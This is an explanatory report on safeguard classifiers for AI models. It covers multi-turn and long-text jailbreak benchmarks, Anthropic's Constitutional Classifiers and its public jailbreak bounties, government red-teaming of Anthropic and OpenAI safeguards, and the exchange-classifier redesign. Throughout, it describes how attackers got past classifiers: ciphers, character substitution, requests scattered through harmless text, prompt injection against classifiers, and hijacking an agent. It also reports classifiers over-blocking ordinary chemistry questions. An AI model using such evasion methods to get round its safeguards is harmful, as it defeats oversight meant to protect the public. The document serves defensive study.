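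Attacks that developed over several turns were harder to detect. The chosen probe missed 26% of them and flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and flagged 20%. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds by giving a false positive on everyday traffic ten times the weight of a miss, because real attacks are rare. This weighting builds the same pressure towards looser thresholds into the measure used to optimise the classifier.

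Zhang and colleagues count errors by conversation, which is closer to what a user experiences. Even the best version of their system, when allowed to halt 5% of harmless conversations, missed between 3% and 13% of attacks in four machine-written test sets. It missed 20% and 47% in two sets based on attacks by human testers, and the higher figure was for a target model instructed to comply. Halting 5% of harmless conversations would be far too much for most products, and a lower limit would mean more missed attacks.

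Zhang and colleagues' system can also set the threshold from a target share of attacks to stop, say 90%. The developer collects a sample of attack conversations. With a sample of 60, the system picks the loosest threshold that halts at least 55 of them before a harmful answer appears. This guarantees at least a 90% chance of stopping a new attack in time, whatever the classifier, as long as new attacks come from the same mixture as the sample. But attackers keep inventing methods, and when Zhang and colleagues tested strategies missing from the sample, the target still held in most cases but not all. The guarantee also doesn't limit false positives, so a system with a poor classifier can meet it by halting nearly every conversation.

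### Tests of the models' own refusals

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed benchmark of refusals in long texts. Each of its 1,543 cases pairs web documents averaging 5,424 words with a short instruction that invites an unsafe response, such as a summary for illegal use. The subjects include crime, insults, bias and politics. All 16 models tested were less safe with the documents than without them. The share of safe responses fell from 90% to 78% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 74% to 40% for GPT-4o, and from 74% to 13% for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

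Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Lu and colleagues ran each long case twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe. If each response independently had a 74% chance of being safe, a model would score 55% under this rule even if length had no effect. This would explain less than half of Llama's drop.

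In a smaller experiment, documents related to the instruction made the four tested models less safe than random words or unrelated documents of the same length did, so length was not the only cause. Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The safety of GPT-4o and its smaller version dropped sharply with the first 500 words of relevant text and changed little after that. These models are old now, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the finding about relevance is a good reason not to test only with random padding.

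*LongSafety* (2024), a separate work with the same title, instead tests whether models recognise a danger more than what they would write, because its ten tasks have them choose among prepared options. Commercial models did best, though open models could match or beat them after extra safety training on long texts.

Other tests increase the number of turns instead of the amount of text. *SafeMT* (2025) used 10,000 samples with images to test 17 models and found that attacks succeeded more often as harmful dialogues got longer. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared asking for help with a harmful goal in one message with pursuing it over a simulated conversation. All three models tested gave much more harmful help in the conversation.

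An added classifier doesn't necessarily make up for this. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 against three kinds of multi-turn attack, which succeeded 83% of the time on average. Adding either of two general-purpose moderation models reduced that rate only to 77% or 78%. Classifiers that a company builds for one dangerous subject may well do better.

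### The multi-turn tests of Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 also covers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without Fable's safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. In the multi-turn tests, a policy expert describes an invented user's persona, goals and tactics, and a Claude model writes that user's messages to the tested model. Anthropic grades each conversation against a rubric for its risk area and reports the share in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas because some rubrics are harder than others.

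The results for two areas were as follows:

| Version tested | Child safety | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without deployment safeguards | 89% (±5) | 54% (±14) |
| Fable 5 with classifiers, through the developer interface | 88% (±5) | 58% (±14) |
| Fable 5 with classifiers and Claude.ai's standing instructions | 96% (±3) | 96% (±6) |

Turning on the classifiers made no measurable difference in either area. That is unsurprising, since Fable's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model and frontier AI development. The improvement came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude.ai adds to every conversation. These figures therefore describe the model's own behaviour and are not evidence about the classifiers. (Anthropic tested the cybersecurity classifiers separately, partly with an automated attacker that could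 take up to 400 turns.)

On single messages, both versions gave harmless responses in 100% of the child safety tests and over 99% of the suicide and self-harm tests. The large gap between these figures and the multi-turn scores doesn't isolate the effect of length, because one poor answer fails a whole conversation. A conversation can also fail without containing dangerous instructions. The reviewers' complaints included naming a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned and suggesting substitutes for self-harm.

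Anthropic's reviewers considered Mythos 5's clearest strength to be its reasoning about the whole conversation. In one test, an invented user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, as if each were a separate technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what its earlier answers already provided when combined. The reviewers also found that it sometimes gave more technical detail than necessary at the start, before the user's purpose was clear.

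### Pieces, summaries and review across conversations

A fairly simple remedy for dilution is to cut a long text into pieces and classify each one. Chen and colleagues flag the whole text if any piece looks unsafe. This raised the average F1 score of six guardrails, which falls with both misses and false positives, from 65 to 82 out of 100 on their main benchmark. The guardrails that already performed well gained little. They also tried strengthening the parts of each guardrail that respond most to unsafe passages, which took less computation but raised the average score only to 76.

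Classifying a text in pieces means reading most of it a second time. Each piece also adds another chance of a false positive, as extra exchanges do. With 100 pieces and an error rate of 0.05% each, a harmless text would have a 4.9% chance of being wrongly blocked. Checking pieces separately also cannot catch a request whose parts are harmless until they are combined. A sensible system would therefore check at several scales, such as the latest exchange, the last few exchanges and, less often, the whole conversation.

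A cascade can limit this cost. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the rest, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every case, though the margins of error were wide.

Running summaries address cases where a message's meaning depends on something much earlier in the conversation. If the classifier reads a short summary and the newest exchange, the computation per exchange stays about the same however long the conversation gets. Lu and colleagues used a summary in the system that graded their benchmark, where one model summarises the documents, another lists the possible risks and a third gives the verdict. On 500 test cases, the system was right 92% of the time, compared with 89.6% without the summary and 84% to 87% for four single classifiers.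 However, a summary can leave out the detail that matters, and the model that writes it still has to find that detail in the same long text.

Mishra and colleagues' system keeps running scores of how far a conversation has moved from its starting point, how much sensitive information has accumulated and whether refusals are becoming rarer. They trained it on artificial eight-turn conversations. On three-turn conversations written by people, it scored a harmful conversation higher than a harmless one 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3Guard, an open guardrail that read the full transcript, did so 99.7% of the time, and Llama Guard 3 did so 70% of the time. The test conversations were short, and the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

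They also found that every harmful conversation in an existing collection had three user turns and every harmless one had only one, so a program that just counted turns would have scored perfectly. A test of long conversations needs harmless conversations as long as the harmful ones.

ChatGPT now uses "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). ChatGPT can use them in later conversations, for a limited time and only where they bear on a serious safety concern. In tests of difficult cases spread across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, the wider set of updates improved them by 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't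 give the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how many failures remain. These tests again measured the model's responses, not a classifier that blocks them. So far the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, although OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

A user can reset every running score and summary by starting a new chat, unless a record lasts beyond the conversation. Keeping such a record conflicts with privacy, especially for business customers whose contracts say that OpenAI retains none of their data. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a planned compromise called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems would look for patterns of serious abuse in content that stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff would have no access to the content, and the company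 would keep only narrowly defined signals of any abuse detected.

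## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025

Most of the guardrails in the long-text tests were general-purpose. In early 2025 Anthropic tried a narrower pair of classifiers, designed to detect only content about weapons of mass destruction, and offered prize money to anyone who could get past them. This was the first large public test of this kind of layered system.

Constitutional Classifiers are named after their "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes which content to block and which to allow. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

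### From a written list to training examples

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published covers chemical weapons. Its forbidden list includes ways to acquire, produce and deliver the most tightly controlled chemicals, and ways to get around export controls and suppliers' checks. The allowed list is much longer. It includes common medicines and the chemistry of cooking, batteries and school laboratory work, but also harmful topics unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money. The classifier was supposed to ignore these harmful topics, presumably because the main model refuses them itself.

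Anthropic turned the list into training data as follows:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to answer anything, wrote requests for the categories in both halves of the list.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removed the cases where the first had refused anyway.
4. Software produced rewritten variants of what remained, such as translations, each with the label of its original.
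5. The team added ordinary harmless requests, which it had collected from contractors and not from customers' conversations.

This method lets a company change what a classifier blocks by editing the list and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks to learn from. Anthropic did something similar when it rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026.

Adding examples from the allowed half of the list to the training data improved robustness by over 40% at the same limit on false positives. A classifier that can't distinguish a weapons question from chemistry homework needs a high threshold to avoid blocking the homework, so it misses more weapons questions.

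Adding more attack data didn't always help. For the prototype, a model also wrote multi-turn attacks, first as an outline and then message by message. In many of these, the target model answered something other than the question asked, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The team therefore kept only the attacks whose answers overlapped enough with those of an unguarded model. It left such data out of a later version because the harmless examples that went with it were too close to the forbidden categories.

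### Training the two classifiers

The input classifier's template addresses both evasions discussed in this report. It includes a warning that a harmful request may appear within a large amount of harmless-looking text, and an instruction to flag any completely unintelligible conversation. The rule against coded replies applies regardless of their content, so it would, by design, produce false positives for users with an innocent interest in codes.

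The output classifier's training is less obvious, because each example has one label but the classifier has to give a score after every token. Let $y$ be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let $p_t$ be the score after token $t$. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y\log p_t + (1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer. The sum is small when the scores are close to the label from the first token on. (A second term, left out here, keeps the classifier in practice at predicting ordinary text.)

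Since a single high score is enough to stop an answer, training on the highest score so far would match actual use best, but then only the highest-scoring token is adjusted at each step, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one measure to the other:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega\,\max_{s \le t}\sigma(z_s)$$

Here $\sigma(z_t)$ is still the score computed from one token's raw value, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose a harmless answer scores 0.02 throughout except for one token at 0.9. Early in training, that token counts as one mistake, but late in training every token after it also counts as 0.9, so the classifier learns to avoid isolated spikes.

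Predicting a verdict in words, as the input classifier does, was also more accurate for checking answers. Anthropic accepted the less accurate design because it simplified checking an answer while the user was already reading it.

### Three tests with different rules

Anthropic tested different versions of the system in three ways. The figures are easy to mix up, partly because the two tests with human attackers each took a few thousand hours. In all three tests, a language model graded each answer by comparing it with answers from a model without safeguards.

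| | Prototype with invited testers | Automated test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Ten, on chemical weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| What counted as a harmful answer | At least half the score of a typical unguarded answer | At least a quarter of the topics in unguarded answers, and no fewer than two | Enough shared detail with an unguarded answer, in the grader's judgement |
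| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 percentage points more refused | No figure published |
| Added computing cost | High, without a figure | 23.7% | No figure published |

### The prototype and its 183 testers

For the first test, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Anthropic offered participants up to $15,000 to find, within two months, a single method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (range about 3,200 to 7,400), which is why Anthropic says "over 3,000 hours".

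Nobody succeeded. Nine of the reports passed the half-detail mark on more than six questions, but no report contained answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five. The best tester got six such answers across all their reports. Testers succeeded on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in more than 30, so a test with other questions might have ended differently.

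Some of the rules favoured the testers. Anthropic told them how the system was built, and after their first submission it told them which answers had passed and let them try again. Other conditions favoured the system, above all its very high refusal rate. Testers also earned no extra prize money for giving more than half the detail, so they had little reason to seek fuller answers, which may partly explain the result at the stricter threshold.

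One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it turned out that the software had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the deployment rather than the classifiers. That is fair as a judgement of the method, but an attacker would still have received the text.

They also made a rough estimate of what the best tester's success would be worth to someone building a weapon. Suppose that every step of the project has to work, and that a step works 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. If the attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half for the rest, the chance of success per step is

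$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Over 50 steps, an attacker would succeed about once in 13 tries with an unguarded model ($0.95^{50}$) and about once in 500,000 with the classifiers in place ($0.77^{50}$). The gap depends heavily on the assumption that a failed step ends the project. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people can notice a mistake and ask again, and they offer the calculation only as an illustration.

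### The automated test

For the second test, Anthropic built smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and placed them around a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team generated attacks automatically by combining published jailbreaks, methods from the company's own red-teaming, and changes to the text such as ciphers and translation. The team discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model.

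Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 prompts. The research paper describes the main test set as "held-out" attacks, built with methods not used in the classifiers' training, and mentions a subset of 5,681 such prompts. An appendix reports that the system blocked 96.7% of a set of 10,000, so the 4.4% may come from the smaller, harder set. VentureBeat wrongly described the 10,000 test prompts as training data, which would have made the result much less impressive.

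No single way of changing the text got answers to all ten questions, which suggests that none was a universal jailbreak. Because the prompts were fixed, this is weaker evidence than the same result from human testers, who can adapt when a prompt fails.

The paper also reports that the output classifier sometimes stopped harmful answers too late. In 117 of the 10,000 cases, the part a user would have seen before the cut-off was already harmful.

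The new classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. This figure is not directly comparable with the prototype's 44%, because the new classifiers covered only chemical weapons. An improved system covering the prototype's wider range of subjects refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is a fairer comparison and still a very large improvement.

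Some users were also blocked more often than average. In everyday conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% on an easier exam. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem was probably that small models couldn't follow advanced chemistry.

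Most of the classifiers' computation went to processing users' inputs. In the sample behind the estimate, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600, so the input classifier processed 97% of the text. The trained classifiers used less computation, stopped more attacks and refused fewer ordinary requests than the alternatives in the comparison, which used the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier with written instructions and no special training.

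### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a public website. The demonstration had eight levels with one question each. Passing all eight counted as a universal jailbreak only if the same method worked on every question.

On the first day, VentureBeat reported a fault in the website that let people advance without jailbreaking anything. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that someone had done so, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). By the end of the challenge, four participants or teams had passed every level, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

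A second participant came close to a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic called borderline. The method needed considerable changes for some questions, and for the last one it only worked when the prompt already contained parts of the answer. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two participants used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

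The published figures of about 3,700 hours and over 300,000 chats cover only the 339 participants who passed at least one question. Altogether, 13,960 people tried, in more than 800,000 chats and an estimated 10,000 hours or more, and about 98% of them passed none. The figures for the 339 give a better idea of skilled effort, while the full totals show how rarely casual attempts worked.

The grader was a Claude model, and it sometimes refused to grade dangerous material. It refused about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic later found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run, and it regraded the two participants who had stopped just short of the last level.

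Anthropic argues that the demonstration made attacks easier than in real life. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Both points are reasonable, though the second depends on the company noticing successful attacks, and the most successful ones may not trigger the classifiers. Communications of the ACM quoted Mrinank Sharma, who led the team, as saying that the question was how much effort a jailbreak would take, since enough effort deters many people.

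### Altered text and long inputs in the results

Some successful attacks in the demonstration used altered text. Anthropic lists ciphers and other encodings that got answers past the output classifier, and harmless words substituted for dangerous ones, along with role-play and prompt injection. The company didn't report how much each approach contributed, and its 4.4% figure for the automated test also combines all kinds of attack, so neither result gives a success rate for altered characters.

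Disguised text also makes grading harder. In the automated test, one model had to decode answers into plain English before another could score them, and any answer the first model failed to decode could have counted as a failed attack. In the demonstration, a few submissions that the grader rejected would have passed with more decoding.

There is less evidence on long inputs. None of the successful attacks on the prototype used many-shot jailbreaking, which relies on very long prompts. One likely reason is that the output classifier processed only the answer, so a long prompt couldn't dilute its input. Some testers did benefit from long answers, because rambling text earned points from the grader without being very useful. Sharma and colleagues also left the longest examples out of the training data when they compared classifiers of different sizes, so their finding that larger classifiers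 are more robust may not extend to very long inputs.

In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version of the classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later that month it moved the bounty programme to Claude Opus 4. It also made the classifiers part of the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3. Anthropic says these safeguards are not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks. By January 2026 the design had a successor, the exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues.

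Anthropic has also retired the models from the three tests. Its *Model deprecations* lists 28 October 2025 as the retirement date for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 19 February 2026 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

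## Tests of safeguards by the British and American AI institutes

Anthropic gave two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), much more access to its classifiers than participants in the public demonstration had. AISI, part of the British science ministry, has evaluated leading AI models since November 2023. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI also works with both institutes.

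Most of the public detail on this joint work comes from the companies, which each posted about it on 12 September 2025. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and NIST confirms that CAISI helped identify security issues, but both refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings. The companies therefore chose which weaknesses to describe, and they mostly described ones they had already repaired.

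### What the testers could see

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes tested several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They received prototypes before launch and models with every level of protection, from none to full. Anthropic also gave them descriptions of the system's design, a record of known weaknesses and the detailed content rules, including specific forbidden requests. They could see the classifiers' scores, while ordinary users learn only whether the system blocked something.

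OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for AISI, which began testing the company's biology safeguards in May 2025. The tests covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. AISI could read the reasoning that OpenAI's slower classifier writes out before it gives a verdict. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that AISI could examine others separately, and disabled the system that bans accounts.

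CAISI's published work with OpenAI examined whether an attacker could take over ChatGPT Agent while it was working for someone else. CAISI found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, but when it combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, they worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Because the user is the victim in such an attack, the result isn't evidence about classifiers that block dangerous requests.

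### Weaknesses and repairs

Anthropic names five classes of weakness, and character substitution appears in one of them.

| Class of weakness | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection aimed at the classifiers | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards |
| Ciphers, character substitution and other disguises for requests | Improved detection |
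| Disguised inputs and outputs, tailored to Anthropic's defences | Improved the filters |
| Automated refinement of a weaker jailbreak into a universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards |

The first class exists because Anthropic's classifiers are language models, so the text they judge can influence them as an instruction would.

Anthropic gives no success rate for character substitution and doesn't report whether it was enough for a universal jailbreak without other methods. The company writes that its improved systems can recognise disguised harmful content "regardless of encoding method", but it publishes no test results for this claim, which is best read as covering only the encodings the institutes tried. Long conversations are not among the five classes, although some disguises hid harmful content in a wider context.

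The restructuring is probably the most important change. A patch for one jailbreak may leave similar ones working, and Anthropic decided that this jailbreak revealed a weakness in the design. The post doesn't describe the new design. The exchange classifier that Anthropic published four months later may be part of it, since that classifier addresses answers that look harmless by themselves.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI describes the repairs but not the attacks, so it is unclear from its account whether the attacks involved character substitution. Some reports led to changes in the product or in how OpenAI enforces its policies, and others led to more training for the classifiers. OpenAI also improved its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found, and measured the improvement on the same set. This measurement shows whether the repairs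 worked, but it is weak evidence about jailbreaks that AISI had not found.

AISI also found configuration errors that let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Some of that content may never have reached a classifier, so a more accurate one would not necessarily have helped. Calculations about layered safeguards, like the earlier one with a hundred harmful requests, apply only if every message passes through every layer.

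By the end of this work, AISI considered OpenAI's full system much stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak was still possible, but it required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI published its own figures in December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers several companies without naming them in the results. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it got this way were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

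The time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen a great deal for some systems. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and over 7 hours in the later one, roughly 40 times as long. The expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, but needed a new jailbreak for the later one. The increase therefore partly reflects whether the company had dealt with known attacks, and a comparison of two systems doesn't establish a general trend.

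AISI's list of red-team publications had no newer version of these figures in late November 2026. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, give some later results from AISI's tests.

| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024 or 2025 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system, released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
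| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours |

The later tests in the table covered a different subject, so they don't show that progress stopped after 2025. Companies defend biology most heavily, and AISI suggests that subjects with fewer harmless uses are easier to protect. Much of cybersecurity is hard to protect because a defender looking for flaws in a program asks many of the same questions as an attacker. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) lists AISI's jailbreak times as 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that coverage could be uneven within one subject, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

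Protection also differed greatly between companies. Some very recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others resisted specialists for many hours. AISI attributes the difference mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences and which systems it chose to protect. Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are a separate case, because whoever runs one can leave out the classifiers.

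More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Exam scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). AISI adds that a more capable system can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker classifier does not. A company that upgrades its main model but keeps the old classifier may therefore make its system more vulnerable to altered text.

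AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. Developing a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, so eventually someone will offer that ability without good safeguards. AISI thinks strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this and give society time to prepare.

### OpenAI and Google in 2026

AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to retest had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards stopped the attack. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the verified serious cybersecurity jailbreaks from its other outside testers.

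For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models released in July 2026, OpenAI added the classifiers that read a model's internal activity and made the cybersecurity safeguards much more cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that these safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users. AISI's testers, who were experts with inside information, still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing, and these seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

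The same system card reports how much a jailbreak reduced the model's performance. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly impaired the model's work. With blocking switched on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, though that last result applies only to this attack.

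OpenAI also published how many harmful cases its cascade flagged in a set of difficult examples, some from real traffic and some artificial.

| Subject | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged from the answer | Flagged overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but because it is higher than either of the other figures, it probably counts a case if at least one of the two checks flags it. On that reading, the two checks miss the same cases much more often than chance would explain. If their errors were independent, the share of biology cases that both missed would be

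$$(1-0.877)\times(1-0.897) \approx 1.3\%$$

The actual share was 5.2%. For cybersecurity, independent errors would give 5.1%, but the actual share was 19.4%. Both checks missed about four times as many cases as independent checks would have. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer caught less than one additional case in a hundred, probably because the same classifier makes the final judgement on both, using the same criteria for harm. The examples were difficult but not necessarily disguised, so the overlap in missed cases could be larger or smaller under deliberate attack.

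OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's improved resistance to jailbreaks extends to longer sequences of steps. The company has also improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations. Both changes should make it harder to carry out an attack over a long exchange, though OpenAI's summaries give no separate figures for either.

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built at Google DeepMind resembles OpenAI's, but they tested it on prepared examples, not against government experts. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, but the results in its trends report are anonymous, so they don't show how Google's safeguards performed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, names the companies. It reports universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 that cost under $300 each, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below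 an estimated $14,000.

### What inside access changes

Scores help a tester so much because they show whether a change made the attack stronger or weaker, which a blocked user can't see. A combination lock with four wheels of ten digits illustrates the value of such feedback. It has 10,000 combinations, and someone who learns only whether it opened may have to try them all. If each wheel clicked at the right digit, 40 tries would be enough, though a classifier's score is less informative than a click on every wheel.

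This makes it hard to compare AISI's results with those of outsiders. AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, while FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol below its cost estimate. Both results can be correct, because AISI could read the classifier's reasoning and the exact wording of the rules, OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that AISI reported before launch, and the two groups may have set different standards for success.

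Access to separate layers can also reveal weaknesses that an outside test would miss. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of one model with different safeguards. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. With all the safeguards on, every version refused them. Someone testing only the finished product would have seen a perfect result and concluded that several layers were working, when nearly all the early version's refusals depended on the classifiers. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the classifiers.

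Testers can also compare answers obtained through a jailbreak with those from an unprotected copy of the model. Without that comparison, a poor answer might mean either that the safeguards had some effect or that the model didn't know the subject. Tests of the unprotected model alone measure its abilities rather than its safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for instance, measured what the models can do with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled, so its results don't show how easily a member of the public could get the same help.

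Unlike a real attacker, AISI's testers faced no consequences for failed attempts, because OpenAI had disabled bans for them. If, for example, each failed attempt normally carried a 2% chance of losing the account, an attacker would have a 13% chance of still having it after 100 failures ($0.98^{100}$). OpenAI argues that its monitoring would probably detect anyone developing such an attack and eventually lead to a ban. This is plausible given how many flags AISI's attempts set off, but a banned person can try to open another account, and tests with bans disabled could not measure how well OpenAI would prevent that.

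Real attackers have some advantages too. They can work for months, and there may be thousands of them, while an institute has a small team and a launch date to meet. AISI reports the hours it took to discover a jailbreak for the first time, but attackers can share what they find, and the next person may need only minutes to use it until the company notices and fixes it. But AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that its tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether the answers are correct or a novice could use them.

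## The 2026 redesign that reads both sides of a conversation

Anthropic's 2025 output classifier checked only the model's answer, but an answer such as "use twice as much and leave it overnight" could be about bread dough or a poison, depending on the conversation. In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this by getting the model to word harmful answers innocently. The input classifier could similarly miss a request whose parts were scattered through a lot of harmless material, because no single part looked dangerous.

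Cunningham and colleagues tested how much such disguises impair the model by having Claude Opus 4 use two of them while answering GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3%, not far above guessing, with the other. The gap between the two worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that impair the model less.

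Constitutional Classifiers++, their January 2026 redesign, replaces the two separate classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. It uses a cascade and a linear probe to reduce compute.

### The exchange classifier

An exchange classifier scores the request before the model answers, as an input classifier does. As the model writes, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with everything before it, and stores its earlier computations so it doesn't have to repeat them. Cunningham and colleagues didn't train a new classifier for this, because their existing input classifier also worked well when they gave it the answer along with the request.

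They also expected the change to help against scattered requests. The model often has to reassemble the parts to answer such a request, and the result tends to resemble the coded text that the classifier has already learned to block.

To compare the designs, Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for attacking each one with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to at least six of the eight questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. Testers found 13 vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the old design, and 2 in about 226,000 on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and testers reported taking an average of 27 hours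 to find each one. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

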